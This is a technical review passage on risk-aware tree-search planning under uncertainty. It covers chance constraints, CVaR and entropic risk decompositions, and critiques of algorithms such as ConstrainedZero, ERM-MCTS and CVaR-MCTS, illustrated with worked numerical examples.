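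The planner could simply forbid every action with F(b,a) above φ, but then it might have no action left. Moss and colleagues give each belief its own limit φ(b), which starts at φ. After each visit, with err equal to 1 if F(b,a) > φ(b) and 0 otherwise, they set

$$\varphi(b)\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(\varphi(b)+\alpha\,(\mathrm{err}-\varphi),\;\min_{a'}F(b,a'),\;\max_{a'}F(b,a')\Big)$$

where α is a step size and clip keeps the result between the lowest and highest estimated risk at that belief. The search may choose any action whose estimated risk is at most the larger of φ and φ(b). Adaptation can therefore loosen the operator's limit but can never make it stricter.

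The update comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 for predictions on a stream of data. In their setting, err records whether a real outcome fell outside the predicted range, and the method makes the long-run share of such misses match a target, whatever process generates the data. The reason is simple. Leaving out the clipping and adding up T updates gives

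$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_i-\varphi=\frac{\varphi_T(b)-\varphi_0(b)}{\alpha T}$$

where the subscripts on φ(b) count updates. The limit stays roughly between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows.

In Δ-MCTS, however, err records only whether an estimated risk exceeded the current limit. The theorem would fix how often that happens, but not how often the agent fails. If the network estimates the risk of a deadly action at 0.001, err is 0 and the action stays available. The guarantee also takes effect slowly. In one task, Moss and colleagues used α = 10^−5, for which the formula guarantees that the two shares are within 0.01 of each other only after about ten million updates. They acknowledge that planning with approximations may cause deviations despite the convergence result.

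With such a small step, clipping changes the limit much more than the updates do. Suppose φ = 0.01 and there are two actions, each with an early risk estimate of 0.3. Clipping immediately raises φ(b) to 0.3 so that the search can continue. If more simulations then lower one estimate to 0.005, the limit falls by only 10^−7 per update. Unless the search adds a new action, which resets the limit, the action with a risk of 0.3 remains available, and the planner may choose it for its reward.

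The experiments covered three tasks. In Light Dark, an agent must stop at a target but can find its position accurately only near a light. In the second task, an aircraft must avoid another while giving few alerts. In the third, an operator must store carbon dioxide underground without leaks. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed and, in brackets, the average return.

| Planner | Light Dark, φ = 0.01 | Aircraft, φ = 0.01 | Carbon storage, φ = 0.05 |
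|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1% (13.07) | 0% (−0.74) | 5% (2.62) |
| Same, with a fixed limit | 66% (27.47) | 3% (−1.00) | 69% (6.18) |
| Δ-MCTS without the network | 1% (1.86) | 32% (0.00) | 100% (6.87) |
| Trained policy without search | 1% (12.88) | 0% (−0.86) | 6% (2.45) |

A fixed limit led to far more failures, even though it looks stricter. Part of the reason may be that when no action meets the limit, the selection formula gives every action a score of zero, so the choice no longer depends on risk. ConstrainedZero also did better than BetaZero, the planner it extends. BetaZero subtracts a penalty for failures and had to be run with many different penalties. But most of ConstrainedZero's safety came from training, since the trained policy did nearly as well without search.

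A hundred runs are too few to confirm a limit of 1%. The aircraft result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3% by the rule of three, and the single failure in Light Dark with a rate of up to 4.7%.

### Removing unsafe branches and their statistics

A chance constraint averages over everything the agent might observe. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that this hides how the risk is distributed. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, first released in 2022, separate the danger within a belief from the chance of arriving at a dangerous belief. In the notation used here, they require

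$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{every future belief is unsafe with probability at most }\varphi\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where ε is the share of possible futures that may break the rule. The constraint places no limit on how dangerous those exempt futures are. The authors also criticise the pruning in RAO*, which removes an action only when it is certain to violate the constraint, so that the planner still has to check every action that survives.

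Zhitnikov and Indelman's later planner, from *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024), sets ε to zero, so every belief must pass. Whenever the search creates a belief, the planner checks what share of its particles are in unsafe states. If the share is above φ, the planner deletes the action that led to that belief, along with everything below that action, and subtracts the deleted runs from the averages and visit counts up to the root.

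Without the subtraction, UCT would count rewards from a plan the agent can't carry out. Suppose a node has ten visits, six to a dangerous action with an average reward of 10 and four to a safe one with an average of 7. The node's average is 8.8. When the planner deletes the dangerous action, the average falls to 7, and UCT may then choose a different branch at the parent.

Including dangerous actions in the averages can also make a planner too cautious. Zhitnikov and Indelman compared their method with the continuous-space planner of Jamgochian and colleagues, which weighs a safety penalty against reward. In the test, a robot vacuum cleaner had to reach an exit while avoiding a forbidden area. Neither planner had a collision in 70 runs, but the Jamgochian planner never reached the exit. Exploratory moves into the forbidden area worsened the estimates for every nearby position, so the robot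 moved as far away as it could.

The new planner also checks the belief after an action but before any observation. This belief is the average of all the beliefs that could follow, including those after observations the search hasn't sampled. In a task where a robot pushes a puck towards a goal, with φ = 0, 20% of runs were safe when the planner checked only the sampled beliefs. With the extra check, all 20 runs were safe, but the puck never reached the goal. At φ = 0.3, the extra check raised the share of safe runs from 30% to 70% and lowered the success rate from 90% to 80%.

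### What a tree without a hazard certifies

Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner can stop at any time, and the action it returns is safe "with respect to the belief tree expanded so far". This guarantee is stronger than that of CC-POMCP, which meets its constraint only once the search has converged. In the Light Dark task with only 15 simulations per decision, their planner had no collisions in 70 runs, while the baseline had 16.

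However, this guarantee holds only for the tree. If the tree contains no sample of a hazard, the planner treats the hazardous action as safe. A planner that has expanded the short road once, with 500 particles, finds no crash 61% of the time and then accepts the road even at φ = 0. By the two-simulator argument, no pruning rule can correct this. The Light Dark result doesn't test this case because its hazards were not rare. The agent was so unsure of its position that a direct jump to the target could easily end in a pit or over a cliff.

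More simulations reduce this error but create the opposite one. With 500 particles, the smallest share above zero is 0.002, so any limit below that works like a limit of zero. Suppose φ = 0.0015, which permits the short road because its true risk is 0.001. Each new belief has a 39% chance of including at least one crashed particle, and one is enough to remove the road. After ten beliefs, the probability that the planner has removed this permitted road is more than 99%. Zhitnikov and Indelman treat each updated belief as exact and leave the randomness of the particles for future work. They also point out that their constraint requires bounded motion noise, because otherwise the search will eventually sample an unsafe result for every action.

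An agent that is still moving hasn't crashed, so Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner can discard crashed particles before simulating the next step. In one mapping task, a version that kept them eventually deleted every action, including standing still.

### One limit at the start, or one at every belief

Suppose the robot with the bridge sensor has a risk limit of φ = 0.001. If the limit applies only at the start, the robot can take the short road whatever the sensor reports, because its average risk is exactly 0.001, and it earns 10 per trip. If the limit applies at every belief, the robot must take the long road after a report of damage. This lowers its average earnings to 9.48 per trip and its crash rate from 0.1% to 0.02%.

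One reason to apply the limit at every belief is the self-destruction that Ho and colleagues warn of. After a report of damage, the first robot takes three times the permitted risk although a safe road is open. A planner that replans also applies the limit again at later beliefs, and Zhitnikov and Indelman argue that the search should account for this from the start. Ignoring it led to a large loss on a small version of Ho and colleagues' tunnel problem. A policy constrained only at the start earned 12.0 but went over budget in 51% of runs. With replanning, the same method earned 6.1 and never went over budget. The planner that applied the limit after every history earned 10.0, also without violations.

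However, a limit at the start is usually what the operator asked for, and it lets the agent use the whole allowance. A limit at every belief can even make information harmful when the agent can't act on it. Suppose the sensor reports only after the robot is on the bridge and can't turn back. The road is no more dangerous than before, but after a report of damage the remaining risk is 0.0031 whatever the robot does. A planner that must keep the remaining risk within 0.001 at every belief will therefore never take the short road. Removing the sensor would make the road acceptable again and earn the robot 2 more units per trip.

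The amount of reward lost to the stricter rule varies greatly. On a medium-sized Rocksample task, Ho and colleagues' planner earned 11.8, while a policy constrained at the start earned 12.0 but went over budget in 41% of runs. On the largest version, the planner earned 6.6 and the policy earned 10.8. Some of that gap may come from the slower solver rather than the constraint, since both methods had only 300 seconds.

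Zhitnikov and Indelman's rule limits the danger in each belief separately, which also doesn't necessarily protect the whole run. In one of their mapping experiments, with φ = 0.2 and up to 20 decisions per run, 28 of 70 runs ended in a collision. Even with φ = 0.01, 20 independent steps at the limit would add up to an 18% chance of failure. To keep the whole run within φ, the planner must again divide φ among the steps or subtract the risk already taken. The limit at the start better suits an operator who has many similar robots and cares about the total number of crashes, provided that each search starts with the correct remainder. If someone must be able to justify each decision by what the robot knew at the time, the limit has to hold at every belief, and the operator has to accept the lost reward.

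## Which attitudes to risk can a search tree optimise step by step?

A planner that replaces the average reward with CVaR or entropic risk must also change how values move up the tree, because a tree search calculates each node's value from the values of the nodes below it. For an expected loss this is easy. If an action costs c and leads to state s′ with probability p(s′), and Z is the loss still to come, then

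$$\mathbb{E}[c+Z]=c+\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\mathbb{E}[Z\mid s']$$

Ordinary tree search relies on two properties. A parent's value can be computed from one number per child, and the best action at a child does not depend on earlier losses. Most risk measures lack these properties.

### Why static CVaR does not pass up the tree

Suppose a task has two independent steps, each of which loses 1 with probability 0.1. The total loss is 2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.18 and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is 0.2. At τ = 0.1, static CVaR is the average loss over the worst tenth of runs. These are the 1% that lose 2 and another 9% that lose 1, so the CVaR is (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1.

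Whatever happens in the first step, the second step has a CVaR of 1, because it loses 1 in exactly a tenth of runs. If the second step instead loses 1 in every run, its CVaR is still 1, but a tenth of all runs now lose 2, and the static CVaR of the whole task rises from 1.1 to 2. The CVaRs at the child nodes therefore don't determine the CVaR at the parent. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the general problem that the principle behind dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions of smaller problems, fails for CVaR.

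A node could store the whole distribution of future losses instead of one number. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), an overview of the field, mentions that Chung and Sobel studied the full distribution of discounted reward as early as 1987. Storing distributions works for a fixed policy, because they combine correctly from child to parent. But the planner also has to choose actions, and under static CVaR the best action depends on what has already happened in the run.

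*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example using CVaR with τ = 0.1, which is the average of the worst tenth of returns. From state A, the agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise lands in state B. There it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. When the agent plans from A, the worst tenth consists entirely of the cases that reach B, so only the average return in B matters. The gamble averages 0.7, so it is better than the sure 0. But if the planner recalculates CVaR from B with the same τ, the gamble is worth −2 and the agent takes the sure 0. A tree search that replans after every move with the same τ would depart from its earlier plans in the same way.

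### Recording the loss so far

One remedy starts from another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z)=\min_{w}\Big\{w+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-w,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The number w is a threshold, and the expectation measures how much losses exceed it on average. In the two-step task the best threshold is w = 1. In 1% of runs the loss exceeds it by 1, so CVaR is 1 + 0.01/0.1 = 1.1, as before.

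For a fixed w, the planner only has to minimise the expected value of a penalty applied at the end of the run. Ordinary backups can do this if the state records the agent's losses so far. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that an optimal policy can then depend on only the current state and the running loss, as described in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015). The planner must still search for the best w, which is a single number.

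Researchers have considered this method inefficient because the running loss can take any value in a continuous range. The method suits a search tree better than a table of states, because each node represents one history and therefore one running loss. However, the planner can no longer merge two histories that reach the same state with different losses. When it replans, it also has to carry forward both w and the loss already incurred, much as a constrained planner carries forward its remaining budget.

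### Recording the risk level instead

Chow and colleagues tried to avoid the running loss by recording the risk level τ, which always lies between 0 and 1. They built on a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler. Leaving out the immediate cost, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z)=\max_{\xi}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau\xi(s')}(Z\mid s')$$

where the multipliers ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/τ and the adjusted probabilities p(s′)ξ(s′) add up to 1. One can picture an adversary who makes bad outcomes more likely but has a limited allowance for the whole run. In the two-step task, the adversary can multiply the probability of the first loss by 10, which makes it certain. That uses up the allowance. The risk level rises from 0.1 to 1, the second step counts at its average of 0.1, and the total is again 1.1.

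Chow and colleagues' algorithm computes a value for each state at a grid of risk levels, interpolates between grid points, and picks the best action for each combination of state and risk level. They reported that it finds globally optimal policies to any desired accuracy if the grid is fine enough, and tested it on path planning over thousands of states.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this claim is false, however fine the grid. Their counterexample has one decision, and higher returns are better. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first, it chooses between a return of 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it always receives 10. At τ = 0.5, taking 0 gives a static CVaR of 0, because the worst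 half of runs all return 0. The gamble gives −14, and randomising between the two options does no better than taking 0. The best attainable value is therefore 0, but the decomposition returns 4.

The error comes from reversing the order of two choices. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy before the adversary adjusts the probabilities. The algorithm lets the adversary go first, so the agent can respond to each adjustment with a different action, which no real policy can do. In the counterexample, the calculation gives a risk level of 0.6 in the first state, where the two actions tie. If the planner breaks the tie the wrong way, it takes the gamble, whose true value is −14.

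Pflug and Pichler's original decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, which Hau and colleagues suspect is why the mistake went unnoticed. It had appeared in several later algorithms and in an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. The running-loss method avoids the problem because it minimises the same quantity over both the policy and the threshold w, and the order of the two minimisations does not affect the result.

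Hau and colleagues prove that value-at-risk, the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction τ, also decomposes by risk level. Its formula has no conflicting minimum and maximum. But it does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond that edge are. At τ = 0.05, the delivery robot's short road has a value-at-risk of 10, the same as if the robot never crashed, because it crashes on only 0.1% of trips.

### Nested CVaR and events of probability τ^H

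Nested CVaR has a step-by-step rule by definition. With V(s) the value of a state in units of loss, it is

$$V(s)=\min_a\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\big(c(s,a)+V(s')\big)$$

which is the form of objective that the tree searches of Trinh and colleagues optimise. In the two-step task, the second step is worth 1 after either outcome of the first. The first step therefore leads to a value of 2 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, and the worst tenth gives 2. The expected loss is still 0.2 and static CVaR still 1.1.

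A risk measure is time-consistent if it doesn't lead an agent to reverse its earlier judgements. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only such measures are those that apply a static measure repeatedly, so planners that need consistent decisions have few alternatives to this nesting.

The adversary has one allowance for the whole run under static CVaR, but a new one at every step under nested CVaR. Chow and colleagues call nested CVaR very conservative because the worst can happen every time. With τ = 0.1, the nested adversary can multiply the probability of a sequence by 10 at each of H steps, or by 10^H in total. The nested value can therefore depend entirely on an event of probability τ^H. The table extends the example to longer tasks, where each step still has a 0.1 probability of losing 1.

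| Steps | Expected loss | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR | Chance of losing at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |

For five steps, a planner needs about 300,000 complete simulations for a 95% chance of sampling the one sequence that loses 5. It would need far fewer if it could treat all the steps as alike and pool their data. A tree search that treats each history separately can't do that. It reaches the node after four losses only about once in 10,000 simulations, and until it does, it has no evidence about that node, on which the nested value depends.

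The difference also changes decisions. In a second example, Gagne and Dayan add a loss of 5 to the choice between states A and B. The loss occurs only after four successive random events, each with probability 0.1, so its probability from A is 0.0001. If the agent takes the sure option in B, static CVaR at A is −0.005, so the added loss hardly matters. Nested CVaR is −5, so the agent prefers a sure loss of 4 to the 0.0001 chance of losing 5.

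Gagne and Dayan also compared the approaches on a grid where leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left loses 2 and falling off the bottom loses 15. Moves to the right slip downwards twice as often as moves to the left. At τ = 0.18, an agent that committed to a static plan headed right from every position, even on the bottom row. An agent that reapplied static CVaR in each state set out to the right but turned back after slipping. The nested agent did not try for the right exit, even at the start. Gagne and Dayan calculated the committed plan with a method based on that of Chow and colleagues, so it may not be exactly optimal, given the flaw that Hau and colleagues found.

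### Why entropic risk decomposes

Entropic risk needs neither a running loss nor a changing risk level when there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product, so a loss c that the agent has already incurred only multiplies the result by a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta(c+Z)}\big]=e^{\beta c}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,e^{\beta\,\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z\mid s')}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives the rule for a parent node:

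$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(c+Z)=c+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{s'}p(s')\,e^{\beta\,\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z\mid s')}$$

With entropic risk, each child node supplies one number. Applying the measure at every step (the nested version) gives exactly the same answer as applying it once to the total (the static version). At β = 5, each step of the example has an entropic risk of 0.55, two steps have 1.10 and ten have 5.5.

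*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) sets out this recursion and credits the underlying theory to Howard and Matheson (1972). *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) adds that at least one policy that is optimal for the whole task is also optimal for every part of it, which is not generally true of other risk measures. Santos and colleagues call entropic risk the only measure with a dynamic programming decomposition. This claim is too broad unless it excludes nested measures and measures that need an extra variable in the state, such as value-at-risk. The mean and the worst case, the two limits of entropic risk, also decompose.

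Entropic risk is convenient because past losses cancel out, but this also means that an agent doesn't become more careful after a bad start. Suppose an operator can afford to lose one robot but would go bankrupt after losing two. Once the first robot is gone, the operator would want the second to take fewer risks. Entropic risk of the total loss can't represent that preference unless the bankruptcy itself is counted as a further loss.

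Discounting complicates the recursion. If the planner multiplies a future loss by a discount factor γ, then

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(\gamma Z)=\gamma\,\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma}(Z)$$

so a node one step down has to use strength βγ, and a node at depth h has to use βγ^h. With β = 25 and γ = 0.9, the strength is 8.7 after ten steps and 3.0 after twenty. The further away a risk lies, the closer the planner comes to judging it by its average.

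This can change the optimal choice over time, even when the options stay the same. The delivery robot prefers the long road when the strength is above about 0.00126. Suppose it makes many trips, with repairs after each crash, and the operator sets β = 0.002 and γ = 0.9. The optimal plan is to take the long road on the first five trips and the short road from the sixth, when the strength has fallen to 0.00118. But if the planner resets the strength to 0.002 before each trip's search, the robot takes the long road every time. To follow the original plan, the planner must carry the reduced strength into the next search.

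*Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) points out that entropic risk is time-consistent only without discounting. A planner can restore consistency by using the same risk parameter β at every step. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that this version always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. But this version no longer measures the entropic risk of the total discounted loss, and it gives distant risks more weight.

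### Applying a utility to the whole return

A more general approach lets the operator choose any utility function u, which scores a run by its total return. A function that flattens at high returns, such as a square root, makes the agent risk-averse. The planner maximises the average utility. It must apply u to the whole run's return, including rewards already received, because the utility of a sum is not usually the sum of the utilities. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an investment banker who receives a bonus only for an overall profit and so, after a loss, can earn one only by taking larger risks.

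Their planner, NLU-MCTS, follows the usual phases of UCT and changes the backup. When a simulation ends, the planner adds its return R⁺ to the return R⁻ that the agent has already received in reality. It then updates every action on the simulated path with the same number, u(R⁻ + R⁺). Each action's value is thus the average

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{N(s,a)}\sum_{i=1}^{N(s,a)}u\big(R^-+R^+_i\big)$$

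The tree has a separate child for each combination of observation and reward, so each node has a single running total of reward. As Santos and colleagues observe, the method amounts to ordinary search on an enlarged problem in which the state includes that total and the only reward comes at the end.

A second version, DMCTS, replaces UCT's exploration bonus with random draws from several running averages of utility kept for each action. After each simulation, the planner tosses a coin for each average to decide whether to include the result. To select an action, it draws one average at random for each action and picks the action whose drawn average is highest. When there are few data, the averages differ widely, so the search explores more.

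Hayes and colleagues tested both versions on a task with a risk-averse and a risk-seeking utility, and DMCTS achieved higher utility with each. Both versions used the full return, so the comparison is about exploration and doesn't measure how much the full return contributes. With only ten simulations per decision, each search had less than a 10% chance of including an event with probability 0.01.

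With an exponential utility, this method can optimise entropic risk. For losses, the planner minimises the average of u(x) = e^{βx}. Hayes and colleagues did not try this utility, but Santos and colleagues used it as a comparison for their own algorithm. However, at β = 25, a loss of 0 has a utility of 1 and a loss of 1 has a utility of 72 billion, so an exploration bonus of ordinary size has almost no effect unless the planner rescales it.

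### ERM-MCTS

The algorithm of Santos and colleagues, ERM-MCTS, converts the exponentials back into units of loss before it compares actions. Each node keeps, for every action, a list of the discounted losses x₁, x₂, … that followed that action in earlier simulations. At depth h the estimate is

$$\hat\rho(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta_h}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N(s,a)}\sum_{i=1}^{N(s,a)}e^{\beta_h x_i}\Big),\qquad \beta_h=\beta\gamma^h$$

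The search first tries every action at a node once. After that, in the form used for the experiments, it picks the action that minimises

$$\hat\rho(s,a)-K\,\frac{N(s)^{1/4}}{N(s,a)^{1/2}}$$

The planner subtracts the bonus because lower losses are better. The bonus has the form that Shah and colleagues introduced for average rewards. When a simulation reaches the horizon, the planner works backwards along the path. At each node it multiplies the loss so far by γ, adds the immediate cost and appends the result to the list. Santos and colleagues prove that the estimate at the root converges to the optimal entropic risk.

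The lists also include losses from actions the search tried only to explore, and the exponential gives those losses great weight. Suppose an action leads to a point where the agent can choose between a loss of 0 and a sure loss of 1. The agent would always choose 0, so the true risk is 0, but the search must try the bad option at least once. At β = 25, one such trial among 5,000 visits raises the estimate to 0.66, and a sure loss of 0.5 elsewhere would then look better. Jamgochian and colleagues found a similar bias in average costs, but there one bad trial in 5,000 would add only 0.0002.

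Despite this bias, ERM-MCTS did well on two small tasks whose optimal policies Santos and colleagues could calculate exactly. In one, the agent chooses between a state with a moderate cost and a gamble between a low and a high cost. In the other, it crosses a grid by a safer or a riskier path, with a 1% chance of slipping at certain squares. The entropic risk of the planner's runs was close to the optimum for 18 of the 19 combinations of β and K. On the first task, with β = 5 and 5,000 simulations per decision, the entropic risk was 0.215 for ERM-MCTS and 0.242 for the adapted Hayes method, compared with an optimum of 0.216.

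In the largest task, a robot packs groceries. It receives five random items from a catalogue of 23 and puts each one into a bag. Opening a bag costs 10, crushing an item 50 and spilling a liquid 40, with all costs rescaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. The chance of an accident grows with the weight on top of an item. Santos and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each setting, with 5,000 simulations per decision, K = 0.3 and no discounting. The table gives the number of accidents, with 90% intervals for the totals.

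| β | Planner | Crushed items | Spills | All accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapted Hayes method | 19 | 21 | 40 (30 to 51) |
| 1 | ERM-MCTS | 17 | 23 | 40 (30 to 50) |
| 25 | Adapted Hayes method | 0 | 5 | 5 (2 to 9) |
| 25 | ERM-MCTS | 1 | 6 | 7 (3 to 11) |

Raising β from 1 to 25 greatly reduced accidents with both planners. The difference between 7 and 5 is well within the margin of error. Both planners were minimising entropic risk, and ERM-MCTS did slightly better on it at β = 25, with 0.068 against 0.072. Accidents were also common enough for the search to learn about them. At β = 1 there was one every 12 or 13 episodes, so 5,000 simulations could include hundreds.

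### A loss that occurs once in a million runs

The sampling problem is much worse for rare losses. Suppose an action leads to a loss of 1 with probability one in a million and otherwise to no loss. Its expected loss is 0.000001. At β = 25, its entropic risk is

$$\frac{1}{25}\ln\big(1-10^{-6}+10^{-6}\,e^{25}\big)\approx 0.45$$

A planner with this objective should therefore prefer a certain loss of 0.4. But 5,000 simulations of the action have only a 0.5% chance of including the loss. In the other 99.5% of searches, the estimate is exactly 0 and the planner takes the risk. If the loss appears once, the estimate is 0.66, so no search of this size can return an estimate close to 0.45.

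Once a search is large enough to sample the loss, the number of times it does so has little effect on the estimate, because the logarithm compresses errors. In three million simulations, the loss occurs three times on average. One occurrence would give an estimate of 0.40, and six would give 0.48.

Static CVaR at τ = 0.1 can multiply the weight of an event by at most 10, so the same loss adds only 0.00001 and missing it makes almost no difference. Static CVaR is therefore much less sensitive to events that the search hasn't seen, although it is harder to compute step by step. The sensitivity of entropic risk depends on β. A loss of 1 starts to matter when its probability is around e^(−β), which is one in 72 billion at β = 25. Lowering β to about 8.5 would make that threshold match an event that occurs once in 5,000 simulations.

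## How does tree search control the average of the worst outcomes?

A planner estimates CVaR by sorting the total losses of its n simulations and averaging the largest τn of them. With 387 simulations, it averages about 19 losses at τ = 0.05 and about four at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.001, the tail is smaller than one simulation, so the estimate is the largest loss in the search. Nodes further down the tree have even less data. At τ = 0.05, a node with 40 visits has two losses in its tail.

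### What a small sample shows of the tail

Suppose an action leads to a loss of 100 with probability 0.001 and otherwise to no loss. At τ = 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes includes every such loss, so the CVaR is 0.001 × 100/0.05 = 2. If a search simulates the action 387 times, there is a 68% chance that the loss never occurs, which gives an estimate of 0. One occurrence gives an estimate of 5.2, and two give 10.3. The estimates average 2 across searches, but no single search of this size can return a value near 2. The planner needs about 96,000 simulations to get within 20% of the true value at 95% confidence. This is the same number it needs for the crash probability, because the CVaR estimate is the observed frequency of the loss multiplied by 2,000.

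With a narrower tail, the estimate is also too low on average. At τ = 0.001, the true CVaR is 100. The estimate is 100 in 32% of searches and 0 in the rest, so it averages 32.

When losses vary gradually, a planner can use more of its data. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, point out that averaging a handful of extreme losses gives volatile estimates. They work with an alternative that sets a threshold u below the tail, fits a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution to all losses above u, and extrapolates. If a share q of losses exceeds u, the estimate is

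$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\Big(1+\frac{(q/\tau)^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\Big)$$

where σ is the fitted scale and ξ, between 0 and 1, measures how heavy the tail is. Suppose a tenth of simulated trips arrive more than 20 minutes late, and the fit gives σ = 10 and ξ = 0.25. The worst 1% of trips are then about 75 minutes late on average. With 387 simulations, this estimate draws on 39 trips instead of four. A lower threshold provides more data but a worse fit, and Troop and colleagues derive a correction for the resulting bias.

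Extrapolation works only if moderately bad outcomes carry information about very bad ones. This is plausible for delays, but the robot's crash-free trips on the short road all have the same result, so they show no trend from which to extrapolate to a crash.

A planner could instead calculate an upper confidence limit on CVaR, but the limit depends on how large an unseen loss could be. After 387 trips without a loss, the 95% upper limit on the loss probability is 0.77%. If the largest possible loss is 100, the upper limit on CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 15.4, and if it is 1,000, the limit is 154. This dependence is easy to overlook. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, Thomas (2020) withdrew a 2019 paper's claim that its upper limit did not depend on the largest possible loss.

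### CVaR-MCTS: a limit on the tail of cost

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, by Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, describes two planners that maximise average reward while keeping the CVaR of total cost below a limit. The first, CVaR-MCTS, gives each node s its own price of cost λ(s) and its own remaining allowance B(s), which here applies to the CVaR of cost rather than its average. The price starts at zero and the allowance at the root starts at the operator's limit. Selection maximises

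$$\hat Q(s,a)+\beta_R\,b(s,a)-\lambda(s)\Big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\tau(s,a)+\beta_C\,b(s,a)-B(s)\Big],\qquad b(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}}$$

where Q̂ is the average reward and the constants β_R and β_C set the strength of the two terms for uncertainty. After each simulation, the planner updates its estimates along the path and then adjusts the price and the allowance:

$$\lambda(s)\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\eta\,(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\tau-B(s))\big\},\qquad B(s)\leftarrow B(s)-\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\tau(s,a)$$

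Here η is a step size. Applied as written, the second update rule uses up the allowance too quickly. Suppose the limit is 5 and the plan at the root has an estimated CVaR of 3. After one update the allowance is 2, so the same plan counts as over the limit. After three updates the allowance is −4 and the penalty weight keeps rising, although the plan was always within the original limit. A sound rule would reduce the allowance only when the agent moves to the next state.

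The uncertainty terms can also offset each other, because a rarely tried action gets a bonus on its reward and a penalty on its cost. If both constants are √2, the value that Zhang and colleagues use in their proofs, the penalty outweighs the bonus when the weight on cost exceeds 1. The search then avoids actions it has seldom tried, including safe ones.

Suppose the robot has simulated 311 trips on the short road, with one crash of cost 1, and 76 clean trips on the long road. At τ = 0.05, the estimated CVaR of cost is 0.064 for the short road and 0 for the long road. Adding the uncertainty terms raises these figures to 0.26 and 0.39. The safe long road now looks more dangerous, so a higher penalty weight makes the search favour the short road even more. Further trips on the short road reduce its uncertainty term and widen the gap.

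### A margin for what the search has not seen

The second planner, Wasserstein-MCTS, adds a safety margin to the estimated CVaR to allow for errors in the sampled distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the outcomes of the first to obtain the second. If two distributions of cost are a distance ε apart, their CVaRs differ by at most ε/τ. Zhang and colleagues assume that the distance between the sampled and the true distribution shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, which gives the estimate

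$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\tau(s,a)+\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The operator has to supply the constant ε₀. Zhang and colleagues suggest basing it on experience, such as how much simulated runs have differed from real ones.

Suppose the robot crashes once in a thousand trips on a road, but 387 simulations of that road contain no crash. Turning the crash-free cost distribution into the true one means shifting 0.001 of the probability by a cost of 1, so the distance between them is 0.001. The true CVaR of cost at τ = 0.05 is 0.02. The margin reaches that value, and so covers the unseen crash, if ε₀ is at least 0.0197.

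But the long road gets the same margin, because the margin depends on N(s), the number of visits to the node. Both roads also have an estimated CVaR of 0, so if the limit is 0.01, any margin large enough to rule out the short road also rules out the long one. As the two-simulator argument predicts, no choice of ε₀ permits the long road while ruling out the short one. Basing the margin on visits to each action, as one step in the paper's proofs does, doesn't help either. The short road has 311 trips and the long road has 76, so the long road's margin would be twice as large, and the planner would again judge the safe road to be more dangerous.

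The margin also shrinks before the search has run enough simulations to rule out the hazard. With ε₀ = 0.05, it stays above 0.02 until the node has 2,500 visits. Even if all of those simulations take the short road, there is an 8% chance that none crashes.

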